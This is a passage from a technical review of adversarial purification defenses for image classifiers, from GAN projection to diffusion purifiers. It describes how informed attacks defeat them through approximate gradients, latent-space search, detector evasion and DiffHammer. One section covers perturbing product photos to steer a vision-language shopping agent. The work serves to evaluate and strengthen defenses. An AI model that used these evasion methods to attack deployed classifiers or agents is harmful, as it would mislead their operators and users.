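A failed attack and a strong defense produce the same high accuracy, so Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack has failed. One is that perturbations transferred from another model do more damage than those computed directly against the defense, as happened with Defense-GAN on Fashion-MNIST. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such an attack should always succeed, since it could replace a 4 with a 9. When Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Defense-GAN without a limit,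 it fooled the weakest classifier on only 30% of images and the strongest on under 5%.

The remedy is to approximate the gradient. A purifier $g$ is supposed to return an image close to its input, so $g(x)\approx x$ and its derivative should be close to that of a function that changes nothing. For a classifier $f$, this gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

At each step, the attacker runs the real purifier on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and uses that gradient to change the unpurified one. Each step is slightly wrong, but enough of them still lead to an adversarial image. The attacker has to run the real purifier each time, since an attack on PixelDefend that used the approximation for this part too was completely ineffective.

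The linear generator shows why a crude approximation is good enough. If the purifier is a projection $P$ and the classifier's score is $w^\top Px$, the true gradient is $Pw$, but the approximation gives $w$. The difference is perpendicular to the range of $P$, so the projection removes that part of the step, and the rest moves the score in the intended direction. If $w$ points in a random direction relative to a 100-dimensional range in 784 dimensions, a step along $w$ shifts the score about 36% as far as the best step of the same length.

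An attack using approximate gradients reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to 9%, compared with the 46% Song and colleagues had reported. Putting PixelDefend in front of a network hardened by PGD adversarial training did not make the network more robust. Song and colleagues had measured a large benefit from a similar combination, but with a network trained on FGSM examples and attacks that did not get through the purifier.

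### Misclassified images inside the range

Better gradients do not settle whether projection would work if the search were perfect. To find out, Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial images that the generator itself can produce. They searched over latent codes to minimize

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives the wrong label. The result lies in the generator's range by construction, so a perfect projection would return it unchanged. The attack differentiates through the generator only once per step, which avoids the problem of vanishing gradients.

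On MNIST, this attack succeeded on every image, taking less than a minute for each. The average perturbation had to be only 1.46 times as long as without a defense, about 2.1 instead of 1.45. For comparison, changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a perturbation of length 8.4.

A random 100-dimensional subspace should have offered more protection. The estimate in the section on projection implies that it would make the smallest successful perturbation about 2.8 times as long. The range of a trained generator evidently contains more of the damaging directions than a random subspace does. This is not very surprising, because a generator that can draw both 4s and 9s can probably also draw many shapes in between.

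*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that perfect projection onto the generator's range would make a classifier at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as it is to perturbations inside the range. Suppose a clean image $x$ lies in the range and an attacker moves it by a distance $r$. Projection replaces the attacked image with the nearest image in the range, which is at most $r$ away because $x$ itself is that close. The projected image is therefore at most $2r$ from $x$, so the attack fails if the classifier correctly labels every image in the range within $2r$ of $x$.

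But projection does not improve robustness inside the generator's range, and the same paper proves a limit on that robustness for any classifier. The limit covers, for example, a generator whose output never moves farther than its latent code does, scaled so that images are typically as long as their codes. If no class makes up more than half of the images, over 80% of them lie within a distance of 2 of a generated image with a different label. A change of that size might be easy to see when the code has 100 entries and a typical image has length 10, but it would be tiny with 10,000 entries, where the length is about 100.

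The theorem's limit also applies to human vision. If people are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a long code can't accurately model natural images. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence against projection than the adversarial images Athalye and colleagues found.

Some measurements are more favorable to projection. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) reports much higher robustness to perturbations inside the generator's range than to unrestricted ones, in experiments on generated MNIST and ImageNet images. However, the classifiers had been trained for robustness on generated images. Attacks inside the range are also harder to run, because they search over latent codes while the size limit applies to images, so the attacks may have missed some adversarial images.

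### How the imperfect search got in the way

The adversarial images in the generator's range did not fool the real Defense-GAN. The defense's search starts from random codes and stops before it finds an exact match, so it returns a slightly different image. An attack that looks for the smallest possible perturbation leaves the image just inside the wrong class, and this slight difference can move it back.

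Athalye and colleagues therefore also used approximate gradients to attack Defense-GAN. The attack reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55% with perturbations up to about 4.0 in length. This limit is nearly three times the average length needed without a defense, so Defense-GAN still made attacks considerably harder.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, removed most of the remaining protection. They kept the search over latent codes, but looked for images that the classifier would still get wrong after a random shift:

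$$\max_z\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\left(G(z)+\sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right),y\right)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-x\|_2\le 4.0.$$

Here $C$ is the classifier, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong its prediction is, and $\tau$ is random noise rescaled to length $\sigma$. The noise imitates the error in Defense-GAN's search. At each step, the attack averages over 100 draws of the noise, which pushes the image far enough into the wrong class that it stays misclassified despite that error.

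Accuracy fell to 3% with the same size limit and the same Defense-GAN settings (20 random starts of 20,000 steps each) that Athalye and colleagues had used. It fell to 5% with the recommended 10 starts of 200 steps. The shorter search returns more varied images, so Jalal and colleagues had to try noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 for each image, compared with 0.5 for the longer search. Several tries against a random defense may have produced a few lucky successes, but they can't explain a fall from 55% to 5%.

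An imprecise search therefore provides little security, because it moves the image by a modest random amount that an attacker can account for.

### Training on images from the range

A defender can search the generator's range for weak points too. Jalal and colleagues looked for pairs of latent codes, $z$ and $z'$, whose images are close together but produce very different classifier outputs. Neither image has to come from the dataset.

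The permitted distance comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and each image is at most $\eta$ from its own reconstruction. The reconstructions are then at most $2\eta+\epsilon$ apart. If the classifier gives the same answer for both images in every pair of generated images that close, the attack can't change the answer after projection, even if the search finds a poor reconstruction within $\eta$.

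To train an MNIST classifier on such pairs, they started with a network hardened by PGD adversarial training. They found 50 pairs, took one training step that penalized differences between the network's outputs within each pair, and ran adversarial training for five more passes through the data. They repeated this about ten times. The generator was the decoder of a VAE. The finished network classifies images without projecting them first.

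The table gives accuracy in percent under 40 steps of PGD. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that had the best previous result at the smaller size.

| $L_2$ limit | PGD training | TRADES | With pairs from the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93 | 91.88 | 96.26 |
| 2.5 | 76.09 | 69.59 | 95.21 |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs help because they supply new images. Ordinary adversarial training reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but leveled off at about 90% on test images.

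The result at 2.5 is suspiciously good. The network trained only on perturbations up to 1.5, yet increasing them to 2.5 lowered its accuracy by just one point. Accuracy that barely changes as perturbations grow is another sign of hidden gradients listed by Athalye and colleagues. Raising PGD to 100 steps made almost no difference, but a different kind of attack would be a better test.

The method also needs a good generator. If the generator's range lies far from real images, $\eta$ has to be large, and the classifier learns to ignore differences that matter. Training on too many pairs could reduce the network's accuracy on real digits to chance, because the network adapted to quirks of the generator. On CelebA faces, training reduced the share of valid pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%, which left many weak points.

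### Getting past a detector

If a system transforms only flagged inputs, an attacker can also try to bypass the purifier by evading the detector. Transforming every input removes that option. With a perfect detector, flagging would be at least as robust as transforming everything. But if an attacker can always evade the detector, the system is no more robust than the classifier alone. In the earlier illustration, where purification restored 60% of attacked images and the classifier alone got none right, worst-case accuracy would fall from 60% to zero.

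Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and evaded every one. Six were much less effective than reported, even against an attacker who did not know about them, because their designers had tested them against weak attacks.

To evade a detector deliberately, Carlini and Wagner often treated "attacked" as one more class. If the classifier has $N$ classes with scores $Z_F(x)_j$, and the detector's score $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it flags an image, the extra class gets the score

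$$(Z_D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

The extra class scores higher than every real class when the detector flags the image, and lower than the top real class when it doesn't. An ordinary attack aimed at a particular wrong class therefore has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

The table shows the average $L_2$ length of successful perturbations for four of the detectors.

| What the detector checks | Dataset | No detector | With detector |
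|---|---|---|---|
| The image, using a second network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| The classifier's internal layers, using a second network | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Stability when parts of the network are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Stability when parts of the network are switched off at random | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

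The stability check was the hardest to evade, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one they had not completely broken. It resembles VisionGuard's comparison of predictions before and after compression, which may be a good sign for VisionGuard. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the stability check failed. The check still caught 60% of the images, and it would have seemed fairly robust if they had stopped there. A second attack, which aimed to fool many random versions of the network at once, succeeded 98% of the time.

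Another detector worked on MNIST only because of a quirk in the dataset. It flagged images with unusual values along the directions in which clean images vary least. In MNIST, these directions mostly correspond to the border pixels, which are almost always black, and attacks tend to brighten them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement showed no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

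Carlini and Wagner also found that detectors working directly on pixel values failed against strong attacks. This is a reason to doubt the near-perfect detection rates of Kherchouche and colleagues' pixel statistics, at least until someone tries to evade them. DDAD relies on a tuned version of the maximum mean discrepancy. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the basic version failed to distinguish clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images, even in sets of 10,000. The tuned version may do better, but it still needs to be tested against an attack designed to evade it.

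### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to recover the right label. The proof concerns a classifier that can reject an input instead of labeling it. Such a classifier is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right label or rejects.

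From any such system, Tramèr constructs a classifier that never rejects and is equally accurate under attacks of size $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the original system on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search for any image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose the input is an attacked version of $x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The search will always find an image, because $x$ itself is close enough and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, and within that distance the system correctly labels every image it accepts.

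A purifier similarly tries to replace a suspicious image with an acceptable one nearby. But Tramèr's search must find an acceptable image whenever one exists, which could take an impossibly long time for a neural network. A converse proof shows how to turn a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ into an equally slow detector robust at $\epsilon$.

The theorem can be used to check published results. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% for $L_2$ perturbations up to 2.9. If that were true, there would be a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy for perturbations up to 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks.

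The theorem does not prove that those 12 results are wrong or that robust detection is impossible. A slow classifier might be much more robust than any practical one, in which case a good detector would not imply a practical breakthrough. Tramèr doubts this because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by the amount of training data than by computation, and the construction needs no extra data. This argument is empirical and not part of the proof. The theorem also covers only measures of perturbation size that obey the triangle inequality, which excludes the usual way of measuring an adversarial sticker or patch.

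The factor of two also means that rejecting inputs has some value. Among defenses with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, the best detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, close to the best classifier's 39% at 4/255. A system that purifies flagged images doesn't get the full benefit, because it still has to label them correctly.

### What real attackers know

An attacker who fully knows the defense is the worst case, and many attackers know less. They may also have easier options than changing pixels. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that attackers will probably get into most machine learning systems through ordinary insecure software, as they did with systems protected by cryptography. A defender may reasonably accept a purifier that stops only unsophisticated attacks if it lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly.

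Many of the original claims hold up against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense, as in the independent tests of Defense-GAN on MNIST by Hwang and colleagues. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe strong results across purifiers against unaware attackers and a sharp drop against informed ones. An unaware attacker can still succeed by happening to choose the right attack. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) shows that perturbations with a small total change across all pixels get past MagNet, while Carlini-Wagner perturbations do not.

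Some attackers know the defense's design but not its trained weights. Meng and Chen (2017) built *MagNet* for this case. They acknowledged that an attacker with full knowledge could reduce its accuracy to zero, so they trained several autoencoders and picked one at random, much as a cipher depends on a secret key. Accuracy was 80% when the attacker could not tell which autoencoder was in use.

Unlike a cipher's secret key, an autoencoder's secret weights give weak protection if the attacker can obtain similar training data, because a perturbation that fools one autoencoder often fools others. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for perturbations that worked on all of them. These perturbations fooled the defender's separately trained MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10. Their average length rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from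 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

For an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers, the obstacle is the time each query takes. At 0.68 seconds per image, 10,000 queries to Defense-GAN would take about two hours, which is inconvenient but not much of a barrier. Limiting the number of queries per user would probably hinder the attacker more. Athalye and colleagues do not count slowness as robustness, because an attack does the same damage whether it takes one second or ten. Forcing the attacker to use a larger perturbation is more valuable, because the perturbation may become visible.

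Against an attacker with full knowledge, that modest increase in size is most of what GAN-based purification has been shown to provide. PGD adversarial training did much better. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its claimed accuracy, and measured 47% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 9% for PixelDefend. Yang and colleagues report that their own purifier, which trains the classifier and a VAE together so that labels and reconstructions agree, performs about as well as adversarial training even under approximate-gradient attacks. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy under one such attack but 3% under the next, which is a reason to wait for other groups to attack Yang and colleagues' purifier.

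## Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

Defense-GAN did badly on CIFAR-10 because its generator could not produce many real photographs and its search often failed to find the ones it could. Diffusion models can usually generate a much wider range of photographs than GANs can, and purifying with one needs no search over latent codes. The best-known diffusion purifier is DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiffPure lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.8% to 90.0%. Defense-GAN had lowered it from 95% to 44%. The better generator avoids most of the accuracy loss there, but on CIFAR-100 DiffPure still lowered clean accuracy from 80.7% to 61.7%.

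### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise of varying strength to clean images, and the network learns to predict the noise from the result. DiffPure uses the trained network in two stages. It first mixes the incoming image $x$ with noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. DiffPure's main setting is $t^*$, the level at which it stops adding noise. Khalili and colleagues give the usual range as 7.5% to 15% of the full schedule, which would turn the image into pure noise.

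DiffPure then works back from $t^*$ to 0 in many small steps. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and DiffPure subtracts a little of it and adds fresh noise. The classifier receives the final image.

For example, suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1. A perturbation of 8/255 changes each value by 0.063 on this scale. The mixing step shrinks that to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation.

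But the noise doesn't erase the perturbation completely. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation still has a length of 3.3, while the noise typically contributes only 0.32 along any single direction. The network has to remove the perturbation along with the noise, rather than keep it as part of the photograph. A faint stripe of the same strength is more likely to remain, because real photographs contain stripes.

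Unlike projection, DiffPure isn't limited to a fixed range, so it can preserve an unusual object that remains visible through the noise. But the network has to generate a replacement for whatever the noise hides. If the noise covers the lettering on a sign, the network may produce convincing letters that spell something else.

The invented details also change from run to run. In CIFAR-10 tests by Collaert and colleagues, DiffPure averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, but only 73.7% of the images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

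The noise makes attacked and clean images statistically more alike, but Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the output still may not belong to the original class. They call a change of class a purification error, and illustrate it with a one-dimensional distribution that has peaks at −1 and 1. If denoising moves each point to the peak on its own side of zero, an input at 1 ends up at −1 whenever the noise carries it below zero. This happens about 2% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 16% of the time when the standard deviation is 1.

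### How much noise to add

*Divide and Conquer* reports DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet at three noise levels, using a ResNet-50 classifier and a PGD attack on the whole system.

| Noise level $t^*$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96 | 40.63 |
| 0.3 | 72.85 | 48.24 |
| 0.4 | 61.71 | 41.67 |

The paper gives the perturbation size as 8/255, but 4/255 is more likely. Its figures for three adversarially trained networks are identical to those that Nguyen and colleagues list for 4/255.

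Raising the level from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers clean accuracy by about a point and raises robust accuracy by nearly 8 points. By the break-even calculation used for flagging, this reduces total mistakes only if more than about 13% of inputs are attacks. Raising the level to 0.4 lowers both accuracies, because an attacked image must also keep its content through purification to be classified correctly.

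Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, found a similar trade-off without DiffPure's two stages. Their purifier searches within a fixed radius of the input for an image $x$ that minimizes

$$R(x;\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\|\xi+\sigma\,s(x+\sigma\xi;\sigma)\|_2^2,$$

where $\xi$ is random noise, $\sigma$ is its strength and $s$ is the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images. Because $-\sigma s$ is the model's estimate of the noise, $R$ measures how badly the model estimates noise added to $x$. When $\sigma$ is small, $R$ tends to be lowest where the log-probability is flat and curves downward, as it does at a peak. Like PixelDefend, the purifier therefore looks for a more probable image nearby.

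The table shows its percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 8/255. Hoang and colleagues had trained the classifier on both original and purified images.

| Search radius | Clean | Attacker unaware of the purifier | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

A perturbation of 8/255 can be up to 1.74 long, so a search with radius 2 can only just reach the original image. A radius of 3 gives the search more room to escape the attack, but also to move a clean image to the wrong place.

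Stronger purification helped only against informed attackers. Against an unaware attacker, the smallest radius gave the best accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so a defender who expects only such attackers should purify lightly. The reported accuracy against informed attackers may be too high, because Hoang and colleagues approximated the purifier's gradient instead of differentiating through the search.

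NADD, the purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure does, but keeps pulling the image toward a random point near the input during denoising. It doesn't use the input itself as the target because that could restore the perturbation. The pull stops before the last steps. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on until the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

With the pull, the amount of noise hardly affected clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The trade-off instead depended on when the pull stopped. Stopping it earlier generally made the system more robust, up to a point, but lowered clean accuracy.

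On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 71.5% and 38.7% for DiffPure. The most robust adversarially trained network in the comparison scored 63.9% and 39.1%. NADD's lead may be smaller under other attacks, because on CIFAR-10 it scored 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD, and Nguyen and colleagues give no PGD result for ImageNet. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of the same size scored at least 63.4% under both attacks, though its clean accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 90.2% for NADD.

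### Attacking a random defense

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly because they are slow and random. An attacker has to average the gradient over many random draws, and differentiating through hundreds of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. Early tests saved memory with an approximation that overstated robustness. A better shortcut is to compute the gradient on a version of the purifier with fewer, longer steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 48% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under this attack, compared with 82% when the attacker treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged.

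The table collects accuracies for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 from several papers. Their settings differ somewhat, but the choice of attack clearly matters far more.

| Attack | Accuracy (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 89 | Collaert and colleagues |
| Approximate gradients | 72 to 82 | Collaert and colleagues, Sun and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 63 to 67 | Nguyen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues |
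| PGD through a shortened purifier | 47 to 48 | Nguyen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues |
| DiffHammer, average of ten runs | 41 | Collaert and colleagues |
| DiffHammer, all ten runs must be right | 18 | Collaert and colleagues |
| Approximate gradients, random numbers known | 5 to 17 | Hoang and colleagues |

*Divide and Conquer* lists 56.84% for the shortened-purifier attack, exactly ten points more than Nguyen and colleagues report. This is probably a misprint, since Sun and colleagues' independent result agrees with the lower figure.

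DiffHammer, an attack designed for diffusion purifiers, targets the random denoising paths that are easiest to exploit. The attack in the last row is less realistic, because a defender can draw new random numbers for every image. But new numbers also give the attacker another chance with each submission. If one success in ten tries is enough, as it might be for someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, 18% is the more relevant figure than 41%.

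DiffPure's average is still well above the 9% that PixelDefend kept on CIFAR-10 under an informed attack. Better generative models have therefore improved both robustness and clean accuracy, although Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested meaningfully protects against an attacker with full gradient access.

### Matching the strength to the image

Sun and colleagues give each image its own noise level, with less noise for images that look clean. They measure how unusual an image looks by averaging its score over several noise levels and taking the length of the result, $n(x)$. Attacks tend to make it longer. The noise level is then

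$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+\exp\left(-(n(x)-\mu)/\tau\right)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average length for 5,000 clean images, $\tau$ controls how sharply the level rises, and $b$ allows it to exceed $t^*$.

This is a graded form of flagging. A flagging system leaves most clean images unchanged, but here a typical clean image, with $n(x)=\mu$, receives half the maximum level. In return, an attack that looks only slightly unusual still gets some purification, whereas a detector might miss it.

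On CIFAR-10, this method raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 93.3% and its accuracy under PGD from 48.0% to 48.6%. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.3% and robust accuracy from 30.3% to 33.7%. The method also raised clean accuracy for two other diffusion purifiers, but it sometimes lowered their robust accuracy, by up to 1.1 points.

These tests compare the adaptive level with the standard fixed one. A lower fixed level would also have raised clean accuracy, so a fairer test would use a fixed level that gives the same clean accuracy as the adaptive one.

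FlowPure, by Collaert and colleagues, can avoid adding noise altogether. Its training uses pairs of attacked images $x_0$ and clean originals $x_1$. The network $v$ learns the direction of the straight line from one to the other by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1.$$

To purify an image, FlowPure follows the predicted direction from $t=0$ to $t=1$ in small steps. The training perturbations range in size from zero upward, so the network also learns to change nearly clean images very little.

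The version trained on PGD images lost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, scoring 96.0% compared with 95.8% for the undefended classifier. When the attacker did not know about the purifier, it scored 92.2% under PGD and 91.5% under Carlini-Wagner. Under DiffHammer, which targets the whole system, it scored 1.2%, so like APE-GAN it offers little resistance to attackers who know about the purifier.

FlowPure's results were weaker on CIFAR-100, even against unaware attackers. It again preserved clean accuracy but scored 52.9% under PGD, compared with DiffPure's 60.0%. A second version of FlowPure adds noise as DiffPure does and needs no attacked images for training. It averaged 43.1% under DiffHammer on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was only 89.6%.

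FlowPure can also detect attacks, because the squared length of its first predicted direction, $\|v(x,0)\|^2$, tends to be larger for attacked images. This signal identified PGD images almost perfectly when the attacker was unaware of it. For the smaller Carlini-Wagner perturbations, a detector called BEYOND, which compares an image with altered copies of itself, usually worked better. FlowPure hardly changes clean images, so its detector would probably preserve more clean accuracy in front of a purifier that damages them more, such as DiffPure.

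### Web pages and photographs with text

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use small images that show one object. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), Lin, Guo and colleagues tested them on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. In one task, the agent answers questions about photographs that contain writing. In the other, it picks a requested product from five on a shopping page, while an attacker alters the photo of a different product to make the agent choose that one.

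The diffusion model works on 256×256 images, much smaller than the inputs here. One option is to shrink the whole input to that size. Lin and colleagues also cut the input into overlapping 256×256 tiles, purified each one and blended them back together. The table shows how many points each purifier took off clean accuracy. DiffCAP is a diffusion purifier designed for models of this kind.

| Purifier | Photographs with text | Shopping pages |
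|---|---|---|
| *Divide and Conquer*, input shrunk | 35.7 | 16.5 |
| *Divide and Conquer*, in tiles | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Sample-specific noise, in tiles | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| DiffCAP, in tiles | −0.8 | 1.0 |

Shrinking an image destroys small lettering before purification begins. The 4.0-point accuracy loss for *Divide and Conquer* in tiles also depends on taking the most common answer from 20 random runs. A single run lowers accuracy by 10.8 points on average. At 1.4 seconds each, 20 runs take about 28 seconds in sequence.

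The attacks on the shopping pages change pixels by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the products recognizable. Some can also survive the JPEG compression and resizing that web images often go through. Lin and colleagues compared purifiers with transformations that need little compute and reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. The accuracies below come from 60 attacked pages, so differences of a few points mean little.

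| Defense | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy, unaware attacker (%) | Accuracy, informed attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| *Divide and Conquer*, in tiles | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| The same, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion with fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |

On 273 other pages, *Divide and Conquer* kept 83.2% accuracy against unaware attackers, while the best transformation that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount or less kept 44.0%. JPEG does much better when the attacker has not prepared for it. On these pages, JPEG and blurring kept 95% to 97% accuracy against an earlier attack of size 8/255, but only 28% to 32% against the larger perturbations built to survive web processing. A diffusion model's extra computation is therefore most useful against attackers who have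 prepared for ordinary image processing.

On a 20-page subset, a longer informed attack lowered accuracy by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and by 2.5 points for *Divide and Conquer*.

Adding more noise eventually lowered accuracy under attack here too, even when the attacker was unaware of the purifier. Raising a fixed noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy under attack from 51.7% to 85.0%, but it also increased the accuracy loss on clean images from 1.0 to 4.0 points. At 0.4, accuracy under attack fell to 81.7% and the loss on clean images reached 15.5 points.

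Lin and colleagues also compared sample-specific noise with a fixed noise level that had exactly the same clean accuracy, a fairer comparison that had been missing. On the shopping pages, sample-specific noise kept 56.7% accuracy under attack, while the fixed level kept 75.0%. The sample-specific method treated the smooth, visible perturbations like ordinary content and raised the noise level on the altered photos by only about 1%.

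Removing the mask that determines where *Divide and Conquer* adds extra noise made no clear difference to either accuracy. Purifying only the product photos also reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, because the agent bases its choice on the photos. Leaving the background unpurified does not reduce this loss when all the evidence is in the foreground.

### What still favors GANs

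A GAN that cleans an image in one pass is much faster than most diffusion purifiers. DiffPure took 3.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in Sun and colleagues' tests. That is about a thousand times as long as an image-to-image GAN took in Zhang and colleagues' tests, although the hardware may have differed. Projection lacks this speed advantage, because Defense-GAN's search takes about as long as DiffPure.

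Diffusion purifiers have become faster, mainly by taking fewer steps. On an H100 GPU, Nguyen and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds per 256×256 image for NADD, 4.1 seconds for DiffPure, and 47 seconds for a purifier that repeats the whole process eight times. Lin and colleagues reduced *Divide and Conquer* from 200 network evaluations to four, which cut the time for a shopping page from 45.6 seconds to 1.05 seconds without a clear loss of accuracy.

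GANs can also replace the slow part of a diffusion purifier. Removing a lot of noise in one step is hard because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one, but a GAN can learn to produce one sharp possibility. LightPure uses a GAN this way, and Khalili and colleagues reported in 2024 that it was up to ten times faster than diffusion purifiers and twice as fast as earlier GAN purifiers. The speed gap has probably narrowed, because that comparison predates the four-step version of *Divide and Conquer*.

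Even one second is too slow for some uses. At 30 frames per second, a camera system has about 33 milliseconds to process each frame. If a detector flags 5% of frames, a one-second purifier adds an average of 50 milliseconds per frame, which already exceeds that limit, and each flagged frame is delayed by the full second. That delay is too long for a car that must brake for a pedestrian, so a one-pass GAN may be the only practical purifier in a car, despite its weakness against informed attackers.
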